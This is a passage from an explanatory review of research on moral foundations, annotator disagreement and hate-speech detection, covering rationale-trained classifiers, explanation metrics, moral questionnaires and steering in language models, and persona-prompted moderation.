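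Researchers could use the D3code data to test directly whether the six moral scores improve a model's predictions for people who were not in its training data. They could train one version with the scores and one without, then compare the predictions. A third version, trained with the scores shuffled among participants, would let them check whether any improvement came from the moral profiles.

### One rule for everyone

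There is also a case for not modelling annotators' opinions at all. A platform must either remove the remark about the holy book or leave it up, and users can only follow a rule they know beforehand. With a written standard, annotators judge whether the remark breaks the rule against attacks on religious groups, rather than whether it offends them. Users can appeal by pointing to the rule. A rule can also protect groups that annotators think little of, which matters if people are less likely to recognize hate against groups they consider incompetent.

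But annotators can still disagree when they have written rules. The 18 annotators of the Gab collection had trained in person with a manual. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the stereotype study, reported a kappa of 0.23 for the annotators' hate speech labels and an adjusted kappa of 0.67. Together, these figures imply that two annotators gave a post the same label about 84% of the time, compared with about 79% expected by chance. If one annotator called a post hate speech, another did so only about a third of the time. They might have agreed even less without the manual, but training clearly left a lot to personal judgement.

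The values of the person who writes the rules also matter. Newer tools such as Llama Guard, a language model that checks texts against a written policy, let each user supply the definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues object that this only hands the choice to whoever writes the policy. They want affected communities to help define toxicity, and they want the data to show where those communities disagree.

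In the ethics statement for D3code, Davani and colleagues warn that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive doesn't necessarily mean that moderation policies should differ for that group. They don't consider any culture's labels more correct than another's or argue that companies should recruit annotators according to their moral values. They also point out that following a society's values can conflict with fairness to marginalized people within it. If most annotators in a region found it offensive for a man to mention his husband, a classifier trained on their majority labels could learn to flag such posts.

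## Using moral annotations to train and explain hate-speech detectors

Majority labels mark posts as hateful without giving the reason, so classifiers trained on them often rely on single words, such as slurs or the names of groups. Some researchers therefore have annotators label the moral violation in each post and mark the words that express it. Classifiers trained on these marks highlight words that people would also choose, but so far they detect offensive comments only slightly better. Marks made without any moral theory seem to help about as much.

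### Reliance on surface cues

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) showed that classifiers give too much weight to words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". If many hateful posts in the training data mention a group, a classifier learns to treat the group's name alone as evidence of hate and may flag a newspaper sentence about ethnic conflict. The paper penalized the classifier during training for relying too heavily on group names, which made it use the surrounding words more.

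Language models make similar mistakes. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 flagged 71% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. It also flagged 94% of sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, but only 6% of harmless sentences with swear words. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the moderation model WildGuard flagged every example of a reclaimed slur as harmful.

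However, the right label for a reclaimed slur isn't always clear. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked small groups of Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about tweets containing slurs against their own group. Agreement was low in all three groups, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21.

Surface cues can also make a classifier underestimate how hateful a post is. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) discusses a post that compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and ends with a vulgar insult. The post is labelled as hate speech, but a standard classifier gave it a 90% probability of being merely offensive and a 7% probability of being hate speech.

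The annotators of that post marked "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". The words an annotator marks as the reason for a label are called a *rationale*. A moral rationale gives the reason for a moral label. For example, an annotator might label the post as degradation and mark "rabid foxes" as the rationale. Researchers hope that a classifier trained on moral rationales will learn to recognize the comparison of people to diseased animals whichever group it targets, whereas slurs differ by group and language.

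### Scoring an explanation

Researchers score a classifier's explanation by comparing the words it highlights with a human rationale. Suppose an annotator marks "holy book" and "toilet paper" in the remark "I'd use your holy book as toilet paper", and a classifier highlights "book as toilet paper". They share three words, and five words appear in at least one of the two selections:

- overlap (also called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union): 3/5 = 0.60
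- token F1: 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75

A third measure, IoU F1, is the share of texts with an overlap above 0.5, so this remark would count as a complete match.

These scores measure *plausibility*, or whether people would choose the same words. They don't show whether the classifier used those words to reach its decision, which is called *faithfulness*. To measure that, researchers remove words and see how the prediction changes. Suppose the classifier gives the whole remark a 0.90 probability of being offensive, 0.40 without the highlighted words, and 0.85 with only the highlighted words:

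- comprehensiveness: 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50
- sufficiency: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words alone are nearly enough to produce the same prediction.

### Language models and moral labels

Trager and colleagues built MFTCXplain, a collection of 3,000 tweets, to test whether language models can explain hate speech in moral terms. The tweets are in Portuguese (1,067), English (704), Italian (621) and Persian (608). If a tweet had moral content, annotators chose up to three of ten virtue and vice labels, starting with the most prominent, and marked the shortest passage that justified each label.

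The researchers asked two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, whether each tweet was hate speech, which moral labels applied and which words justified them. They used prompts with no examples, prompts with four examples, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are the results without examples:

| Language | Model | Hate speech (F1) | Moral labels (F1) | Overlap with human rationales |
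|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama | 0.739 | 0.324 | 0.347 |
| English | GPT-4o mini | 0.738 | 0.254 | 0.300 |
| Italian | Llama | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| Italian | GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.384 | 0.414 |
| Persian | Llama | 0.695 | 0.326 | 0.313 |
| Persian | GPT-4o mini | 0.642 | 0.231 | 0.266 |
| Portuguese | Llama | 0.642 | 0.264 | 0.287 |
| Portuguese | GPT-4o mini | 0.624 | 0.265 | 0.235 |

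Across all prompts, F1 ranged from 0.609 to 0.836 for hate speech and from 0.183 to 0.440 for moral labels. Five of the 24 moral scores, all for Italian, are above the 0.35 limit stated in the abstract. The moral scores are low even with generous scoring, which counted a model's label as correct if it matched any of the annotator's labels for that tweet.

The order of the languages depends on how the rationales are compared. Portuguese has the lowest overlap in the table. But if each model rationale is compared only with the most similar human one, Llama's overlap for Portuguese rises to 0.557, the highest of the four languages. This may be because the Portuguese tweets had two annotators and therefore more rationales to match. Persian comes first on a measure that compares meaning rather than exact words. The two Portuguese annotators' own rationales overlapped by only 0.55 to 0.63, even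 after a round of discussion.

### A study that ranks models above most annotators

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 English tweets, Reddit comments and news passages labelled by nearly 700 annotators. For individual foundations, the models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the cases where a foundation was present, while humans missed 52.7%, but the models had more false alarms (16.1% compared with 10.1%).

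Skorski and Landowska didn't treat the majority label as the truth. They estimated how reliable each annotator was and how likely each label was to be correct. Suppose 20% of tweets concern care, and each annotator recognizes half of them and wrongly marks 5% of the others, which is close to the study's estimates for humans. If one annotator marks a tweet as care and two don't, the calculation is:

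- care: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0250
- not care: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0361
- probability of care: 0.0250 / (0.0250 + 0.0361) ≈ 41%

A majority vote would record "not care". The estimate gives the single vote for care more weight because these annotators often miss care but rarely mark it when it is absent.

This method may also make the models look better than they are, because Skorski and Landowska added each model as another annotator, so its labels help set the standard by which it is judged. If a model that recognizes 90% of care tweets and wrongly marks 15% of the others also labels this tweet as care, the probability of care rises from 41% to 81%. Human annotators' labels count in the same way, but the model labels every text. Its influence is greatest on the news passages, which have only about 1.3 human labels each.

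The models also did worse at deciding whether a text had any moral content. They ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles of annotators on Twitter and between the 14th and 57th on Reddit, where the comparison included only six annotators.

### How both results can be right

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of score. Skorski and Landowska used balanced accuracy, an average of two success rates that doesn't depend on how common a foundation is. F1 does. Take a model with the average error rates from their study and 1,000 tweets, 50 of which concern purity. It finds about 40 of these and wrongly marks 153 others:

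- balanced accuracy: (0.806 + 0.839) / 2 ≈ 0.82
- precision: 40/193 ≈ 0.21
- recall: 40/50 = 0.80
- F1: 2 × (0.21 × 0.80) / (0.21 + 0.80) ≈ 0.33

The same model scores well on one metric and poorly on the other. If 500 of the tweets concerned purity, its F1 would also be about 0.82. MFTCXplain's F1 score gives every label equal weight, so it depends heavily on rare labels such as purity, whose marked passages contain only about 1% of the words.

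The tasks also differed. Skorski and Landowska tested models on a yes-or-no label for each of five foundations, combining virtue and vice, while Trager and colleagues had models distinguish ten virtues and vices. In three of the four MFTCXplain languages, a model had to match one annotator's judgement instead of an estimate based on several people's judgements. Trager and colleagues also tested older or smaller models, mostly on languages other than English.

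A model can't learn an annotator's labelling habits without seeing that person's labels. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared BERT classifiers trained on labelled tweets and Reddit comments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given only a prompt. The BERT classifiers had F1 scores of 0.38 to 0.80, while Claude's were 0.21 to 0.78. BERT is a much weaker model in general, so its advantage probably comes from learning how these annotators used the labels.

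People also often disagree with each other about reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that newer models agreed with the majority of annotators on about 88% of ethical verdicts. The everyday moral principles that models and people cited overlapped by only 0.35, but the overlap between people was just 0.42. Researchers could run the same models on the same tweets and calculate both scores to find out how much of the gap between the two studies of moral labels is real.

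### Training attention on moral words

Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, used moral rationales to train a classifier. Their method, Supervised Moral Rationale Attention, adapts one that Eilertsen and colleagues had developed with ordinary rationales for hate speech. It works as follows:

1. The classifier receives a comment, its label (offensive or not), and a 1 for each word in the moral rationale and a 0 for every other word.
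2. A Portuguese version of BERT, BERTimbau, adds a marker at the start of the comment and calculates how much each word contributes to the marker's representation. These contributions are the attention weights, which add up to 1.
3. The classifier predicts the label from the marker's representation.
4. Training reduces two kinds of error at once, wrong predictions and attention to unmarked words.
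5. The trained classifier needs no human rationale for a new comment. The words with the most attention serve as its explanation.

The quantity that training reduces is

total loss = classification loss + α × alignment loss

where the alignment loss is the average squared difference between each word's attention weight and its 1 or 0, and α controls how much it matters. Take the words "you bunch of criminals", with the last three marked:

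| | you | bunch | of | criminals | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Attention before | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Attention after | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

The loss can't reach zero here, because the weights add up to 1 and three words can't each have a weight of 1.

Vargas and colleagues list an attention weight of 0.001. If this is α, the change in the table reduces the total loss by 0.00036. Raising the predicted probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.91 reduces the loss about 30 times as much. Eilertsen and colleagues used an α of 10 in their main tests.

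Attention weights are also limited as an explanation because they show which word mattered, but not whether it counted for or against a hateful label. In one of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples, a classifier gave 99% of its attention to a reclaimed racial slur and correctly labeled the sentence harmless.

### The Brazilian comments

The training data, HateBRMoralXplain, consist of 7,000 comments on Brazilian politicians' Instagram posts from 2019. Half of the comments are offensive. Two women with different politics, ethnic backgrounds and home regions added the moral labels and rationales, but the method used only the first annotator's rationales. For 306 of the 3,500 offensive comments, the two women did not agree on any moral label.

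Vargas and colleagues call the offensive comments hate speech, but the definition they gave to language models includes any comment with a pejorative expression. "Shitty colonialist", for example, is in the hate category. By definitions used elsewhere in hate-speech research, many of these comments are merely offensive. Insults are part of what the label means in this dataset, so a classifier that relies on them isn't being misled by surface cues. This makes the dataset a poor test of whether moral training reduces that reliance.

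The moral labels can be surprising too. One comment reads, in translation, "Celebrating the death of millions of Jews? Stupid, disgusting." The question has an authority label, "disgusting" has a purity label and "stupid" has a harm label. Many readers would put the harm label on the mass deaths instead, and might think the writer was condemning the celebration.

### Small gains and a drop in sufficiency

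These are the results for BERTimbau on the task of recognizing offensive comments:

| Measure | Without moral rationales | With moral rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| F1 | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| IoU F1 | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| Token F1 | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.066 | 0.043 |

The paper's table implies an accuracy gain of 0.0085, or six more correct answers on 700 test comments, though the text gives the gain as 0.0004. The highlighted words matched the human rationales more often, which is what the training rewards.

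The method improved performance consistently only for BERTimbau, although Vargas and colleagues write that it does so without naming this exception. BERTimbau's F1 for moral labels rose from 0.757 to 0.772. With multilingual BERT, F1 for moral labels fell from 0.197 to 0.170, and F1 for offensive comments stayed at about 0.50. A simple word-count classifier reached 0.82 on the offensive comments, so multilingual BERT's training probably failed.

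The abstract reports a decrease in sufficiency, which is an improvement because sufficiency measures how much the classifier's probability for its prediction drops when it sees only the highlighted words. The average drop was 4.3 percentage points, instead of 6.6. The training had directed attention to words that were nearly enough for the prediction on their own.

But comprehensiveness also fell, which is a change for the worse. Removing the highlighted words lowered the probability by 15.3 points instead of 17.3, so the classifier relied on them slightly less than before. This can happen because comments often contain several clues. In "stupid, disgusting", either word is enough to recognize an insult, and removing one leaves the other. Vargas and colleagues describe the new explanations as more concise, but neither measure depends directly on length.

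Both changes may also be due to chance. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained their classifier five times on the same comments, the standard deviation was 0.114 for comprehensiveness and 0.016 for sufficiency, so differences of about 0.02 are hard to interpret without repeated runs.

The paper includes one measure of overreaction to group names, which compares harmless comments that mention a group with hateful comments that don't. If moral rationales had made the classifier rely less on these names, this score should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 0.972 to 0.969.

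### Using hate speech to predict moral labels

In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) work in the opposite direction. Their program, CHARM, estimates how likely a text is to be hate speech and uses the estimate to adjust the text's moral labels. For example, the word "dirty" might have no moral meaning in a post about a kitchen but express degradation in a post attacking migrants.

CHARM is based on Llama 3.1 8B. It first learns the five older foundations from tweets, Reddit comments, news texts and MFTCXplain. It then uses MFTCXplain again to learn virtues and vices, rationales and hate speech. It also receives scores from a word list based on the seven rules of Morality as Cooperation. The hate speech estimate changes each number in the program's representation of a text:

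new value = old value × (1 + γ) + β

Both γ and β depend on the estimate. With γ at 0.2 and β at 0.1, an old value of 0.5 becomes 0.7. During training, the program learns which numbers to raise or lower when a text seems hateful.

Fu and Rizoiu removed the parts of their program one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the hate speech estimate, F1 for moral labels fell in seven of nine tests, and the average drop across all nine was 0.04. The largest drops were for Reddit comments (from 0.69 to 0.55) and the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (from 0.72 to 0.64). On MFTCXplain, F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.45 with ten labels and didn't change with five, although one might expect hate speech to be most informative there. Removing the cooperation scores instead lowered F1 by about twice as much on average. Small differences may not mean much, since the full program's score for Reddit is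 0.72 in one of the paper's tables and 0.69 in another.

Rationales improved CHARM's explanations. With them, IoU F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.62. Both measures of faithfulness also improved, unlike in the Brazilian study. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 to 0.25, and sufficiency, for which lower is better, fell from 0.20 to 0.02.

CHARM also detected hate speech in MFTCXplain better than a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained without moral labels, with an F1 of 0.70 versus 0.64. This gain is much larger than the one for the Brazilian comments, but the moral labels may not be the cause, because CHARM also learned from rationales, cooperation scores and thousands of additional texts.

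### Moral content or marked words

Vargas and colleagues' method can learn little about moral theory when it is trained to classify comments as offensive or not. The alignment loss contains only 1s and 0s, so the classifier never learns whether an annotator marked a word for purity or for harm. Moral theory affects the training only through which words annotators mark. In offensive comments, these are often insults such as "human trash" and "bunch of criminals", which an annotator looking for ordinary hate speech would probably mark too.

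The closest comparison suggests that having annotators mark rationales matters more than basing those rationales on Moral Foundations Theory. Using ordinary rationales for the same 7,000 comments, Eilertsen and colleagues raised F1 from 0.903 to an average of 0.910 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008 and a best single result of 0.923. In the study that used moral rationales, F1 rose from 0.903 to 0.911. However, the two studies trained their classifiers differently, so this comparison could miss a small advantage for either kind of rationale.

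Vargas and colleagues argue that moral rationales produce better explanations than ordinary ones, because IoU F1 was 0.836 with moral rationales and 0.716 with ordinary rationales. But the two scores come from different studies, which compared their classifiers with different sets of human annotations. Ordinary rationales also brought a much larger improvement, raising the score from 0 to 0.716, while moral rationales raised it from 0.761 to 0.836.

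Experiments with prompts give little support to the moral explanation either. Vargas and colleagues asked two language models to classify the comments, with or without also naming the moral value and the words that expressed it. These are the F1 scores for the original Portuguese comments:

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech only | 0.864 | 0.822 |
| With moral values | 0.870 | 0.826 |
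| With a definition of hate speech | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| With both | 0.897 | 0.893 |

The moral question changed the scores by less than 0.01, while the definition raised them by up to 0.08. When the prompt instead included background on Brazilian politics, the moral question raised GPT-4o mini's score by 0.071 but lowered Llama's by 0.011. Vargas and colleagues report that moral framing helped Llama with sarcastic comments, but its overall score with the definition fell slightly, so it must have made new mistakes on other comments.

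A direct test would train the same classifier several times on the same comments, with a different kind of mark each time:

- no marks
- randomly chosen words
- insults from a word list
- ordinary hate speech rationales
- moral rationales

Each set should mark about the same number of words per comment. The Brazilian comments already have both kinds of human rationale, so researchers could run this test without new annotation. They would also have to decide how to combine annotators' marks, because Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, found that methods that preserve disagreement score better than those that use a single yes or no for each word.

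The test comments should include cases where surface cues mislead. *ER-Test* (2022), a framework for evaluating classifiers trained on rationales, recommends unfamiliar datasets, pairs of slightly altered texts and tests of specific abilities. Tests for hate speech could include reclaimed slurs, hateful remarks quoted in order to condemn them, and attacks without insults. Researchers could also change only the group named in a sentence. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model labelled a threat to murder a trans person as hate speech, but labelled an identically worded threat against someone else as exaggerated frustration.

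If moral and ordinary rationales helped equally in these tests, the benefit would come from showing the classifier which words matter. The moral content would probably explain the difference if moral rationales helped more, particularly on attacks without insults. Researchers could check this by training another version to predict the foundation of each marked word, then repeating the training with the same words marked but their foundation labels shuffled. If the advantage disappeared after shuffling, it would have to come from the moral labels.

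## How language models judge offensive text

When a platform asks a general-purpose language model how offensive a comment is, it is using the model as an annotator. Researchers have therefore given models the same moral questionnaires they give people. The models' answers produce moral profiles, which researchers can shift, but there is little evidence that these profiles explain how models rate offensive comments.

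If a model answers the MFQ-2 exactly as Maya did, scoring 4.5 for care and 2.5 for purity, it has a moral profile, at least in the sense that it gives these answers. But it may not rate comments as Maya and similar people do, and researchers can only find out by comparing ratings. Even if the ratings match, the profile may not be the reason. The model might give the remark about the holy book a low rating because its developer trained it to tolerate satire, whatever its purity score.

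### Giving a model a moral questionnaire

Researchers put each statement into a prompt with the rating scale and ask the model for a number. They can record the number the model writes or calculate an average from the probability it gives each possible answer. If the probabilities for the statement on chastity are 10% for a 1, 50% for a 2, 30% for a 3 and 10% for a 4, the average is 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.4.

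In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues gave the older questionnaire to several versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They also told the models to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative. When DaVinci-002, a version of GPT-3, answered as a liberal, its scores moved closer to those of human liberals, and were closest to those of liberals in Korea. The scores of PaLM and three other versions of GPT-3 did not shift like this. These models are long outdated, but researchers still use the method. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024), for example, gave the questionnaire repeatedly to openly available models, with a neutral prompt and with three political identities.

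*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists several objections from earlier research. One is that a model's moral answers are unstable, because it may adapt them to whoever seems to be asking. Another is that a model's answers can be so similar every time that researchers can't use factor analysis to check whether its six purity answers measure one thing.

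A model's answers about general principles can also conflict with its judgements of concrete cases. This is the most serious objection for research on offensive language, because rating a comment means judging a concrete case. A model may rate chastity as important and still rate a crude joke about virginity as acceptable.

### Moral directions inside models

Yu and colleagues looked for moral foundations in the models' internal calculations instead of relying on their answers alone. They studied seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, released in 2024 and 2025. They tested each one both before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a program that continues text into an assistant. Their method had four steps:

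1. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of the five older foundations, and as many about breaches of mere social convention.
2. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. To find a "purity direction", they subtracted the average activations for a contrasting set of scenarios from the average for purity scenarios.
3. They ran Reddit posts with human moral labels through the model, without showing it the labels, and measured how far each post lay along each direction.
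4. They added a direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered the MFQ-2. This is called steering.

Here is an invented example of the second and third steps, with only two numbers per text. If purity scenarios average (4, 1) and the other scenarios average (2, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so only the first number affects how far a text lies along the purity direction. A post with activations of (3, 5) lies further along it than a post with (1, 2) because its first number is larger.

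In the models without post-training, moral posts were separated from the baseline of social conventions by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations across all 35 combinations of model and foundation. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a random moral post would lie further along the direction than a random baseline post 55% to 69% of the time. This is well short of the "highly separable" foundations that the paper describes, even though Yu and colleagues used the layer of each model where the separation was largest.

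They see the separate directions as support for theories with several moral concerns over Kurt Gray's theory that all moral judgments are based on harm. But a model that only sorted texts by subject would also separate purity from loyalty, because texts about purity discuss bodies and sex, while texts about loyalty discuss countries and teams. Gray's theory is about why people condemn an act, and a difference between texts can't show that.

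The directions existed before post-training, so they must come from ordinary text. Post-training then changed them differently in different models, increasing the separation for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model but reducing it for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

The steering results are stronger evidence. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, questionnaire scores rose or fell almost linearly with the amount of steering. Steering also shifted answers about politics, and the binding foundations made them more conservative. Yu and colleagues then broke the directions down into narrower features. In one Llama model, for example, care included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation moved scores more than steering with the whole direction.

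These models therefore have internal directions that influence their questionnaire answers, so their moral profiles are not just a result of how the questions are worded. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the same directions influence ratings of offensive comments.

### Six models and the celebrity comments

Lo and colleagues compared six small models' ratings of the CADE comments with those of their 57 annotators. The models, released between 2022 and early 2025, were OLMo 7B, BLOOMZ 3B, OPT-IML 1.3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. For each celebrity, they calculated the F1 score of each model's ratings against the majority rating in each group of annotators.

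OLMo better matched the moral cluster with weaker binding foundations for five of the six celebrities. OPT-IML better matched the other cluster in four of five cases. BLOOMZ and DeepSeek matched men better than women for every celebrity, and OPT-IML did so for five. OLMo and Ministral were the closest to women, matching them better than men for three celebrities. BLOOMZ always matched students best, and Llama and Ministral matched activists worst for five celebrities. Lo and colleagues conclude that moral perspectives differ between models.

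A simpler explanation is that the models tended to give low ratings. For the celebrities where all or nearly all the models matched the same group better, the table compares that group's average unacceptability rating with the other group's.

| Comments about | Group the models matched better | Its average rating | Other group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tate | Stronger binding foundations | 1.66 | 1.78 |
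| Ellen DeGeneres | Weaker binding foundations | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| Halle Bailey | Weaker binding foundations | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Halle Bailey | Men | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Kanye West | Men | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Andrew Tate | Men | 1.77 | 1.73 |

In five of the six rows, the better-matched group was also the more lenient one. Activists, whom the models generally matched worst, gave the highest ratings overall. A model with no moral profile could produce this pattern if it rarely gave ratings of 3 or 4. Comparing the models' average ratings with each group's would be a simple way to check this.

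The models also answered a different question from the annotators. Annotators rated how unacceptable a comment was, while the models rated how much a text "contributes to shaming or degrading a subject". Someone who thinks Tate deserves to be shamed could call a comment both shaming and acceptable. Each comment also had only about six annotators, on average fewer than two of them from the smaller moral cluster, so that cluster's "majority" was often one person's opinion.

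Lo and colleagues did not give the models the moral questionnaire, so their comparison can show which people a model agrees with, but not whether it shares their moral profile.

### Whose ratings models match

Larger studies have compared models' labels with those of demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) used three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models produced 75,223 labels for four datasets on offensiveness, politeness and toxicity, with three prompts for each text.

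The models' agreement with annotators depended little on gender, race or education. Brown and colleagues express the differences as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.50 means that a model agrees equally with both groups. A value of 0.55 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22, so a model that agreed with 70% of one group's ratings would agree with about 74% of the other's. The group they agreed with more also varied by dataset. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

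Disagreement among the annotators was by far the best predictor, partly because when five annotators split three to two, no label can match more than three of them.

Brown and colleagues conclude that it is not a substantial concern that models under-represent particular groups, but their categories are too broad to support this fully. They put all non-white annotators in one group, which could hide a model that agrees more with Asian annotators and less with Black ones. They also had no moral scores, so their results can't show whether models favour people with a particular moral profile.

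In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues examined about 220,000 annotations from five datasets of offensive language. The annotators' race influenced whose ratings the models matched, but the effect varied between datasets. The difficulty of the text, the annotators' general sensitivity and the agreement within each group explained more than race did. General sensitivity could also explain the CADE results.

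The choice of model can also matter a great deal. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes tested moderation systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences, including some that used a slur but praised the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated the slur as harmful even in sentences of praise, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment.

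### Assigned identities

Researchers can test whose judgments a model matches by default, or they can tell it to judge comments as a particular kind of person, called a persona. Most persona studies vary something other than moral foundations.

In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied personality using the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator. This popular test, whose scientific validity is limited, sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits, such as "thinking" or "feeling". First, 293 people at a university judged 20 tweets, half of which were labelled as hate speech in the original dataset. People of one "feeling" type called 67.5% of the tweets hate speech, while people of three other types called fewer than half hateful. These differences are uncertain because there were only 18 people per type on average.

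The researchers then gave the 16 personalities to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024. In Qwen2.5, two personas that differed in a single trait disagreed on 63% of the posts in one dataset, while another such pair disagreed on only 8%. "Thinking" personas made all four models more likely to label posts as hate speech, whereas in the survey, people of "feeling" types tended to see more of it.

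In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) varied the gender, race, religion, politics and sexuality of the personas they gave to language models. They used three models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B) and an existing collection of about 40,000 comments that people had rated for hate speech. In one version of the prompt, a model played, for example, a woman judging a comment. In the other, it played a woman predicting how men would judge the comment.

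The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the two groups in each pair, first for real people and then for personas.

| Groups | People | Nemo, judging as each group | Llama, judging as each group | Llama, predicting the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
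| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Nemo's personas agree with each other about as much as real groups do in every pair except liberals and conservatives, and Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo may be the best choice for preserving differences between groups. But this agreement does not show that the personas imitate real groups, because two personas can agree by making the same mistakes. When the researchers compared Nemo's personas with the real judgements of the opposite group, kappa was between −0.10 and −0.02, slightly worse than chance. Real groups agree with each other far more than that, so Nemo was not imitating either group.

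Without a persona, Nemo's agreement with the human majority was between 0.53 and 0.71. That range comes from a different selection of comments, but the contrast suggests that the persona prompt disrupted the model's judgements rather than adding a perspective.

Llama did better when asked to predict another group's judgements. Its agreement with the real group was between 0.39 and 0.51, compared with 0.00 to 0.50 when it judged as its own persona. However, it may simply have become a better annotator overall. When Llama switched from judging as a woman to predicting men's judgements, its agreement with men rose from 0.03 to 0.43, but its agreement with all annotators rose almost as much, from 0.04 to 0.39. In three of the five pairs, Llama's predictions also understated the differences between the groups.

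*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that personas improved hate speech classification but did not match the real groups they represented. Models tended to flag too much content with or without a persona. According to MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that demographic personas made models less confident without bringing them closer to human ratings.

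### Political personas and safety training

Political personas have a more predictable effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing and right-wing personas each detected more of the hate speech aimed at their own side. University of Queensland (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. The researchers gave a political test to personas from a database of 200,000 and had 400 of the more extreme ones identify hateful content. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but precision and recall shifted in line with the personas' politics, so a platform that checked only accuracy would miss the bias.

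*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) examined whether safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, makes them more or less biased. Models with more of this training were right about hate speech 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for models with little of it, and their judgements were harder to change with political personas. This contradicts some people's expectation that models with little safety training are more objective. All the models had trouble with irony, were overconfident and did better for some targeted groups than for others.

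The accuracy gap is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, gave 78.7% instead of 69.0%, so the gap has shrunk from 14.6 points to 4.9. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also caution that they compared models as companies and users deploy them, and that these models may differ in more than safety training. Testing the effect of safety training alone would require two copies of the same model, only one of them with the training.

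Yu and colleagues made nearly this comparison, but they studied post-training as a whole and steered the models internally. Post-training made the moral scores of Qwen models two to four times harder to shift, but made those of Mistral and the smaller Llama model easier to shift. Resistance to a political persona may therefore depend on how a developer trains a model, rather than result from safety training in general.

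### Assigned moral values

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied moral foundations but measured political views rather than offence. It tested 12 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Each prompt contained answers to the older moral questionnaire that either accepted or rejected every item for one foundation. The model then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian).

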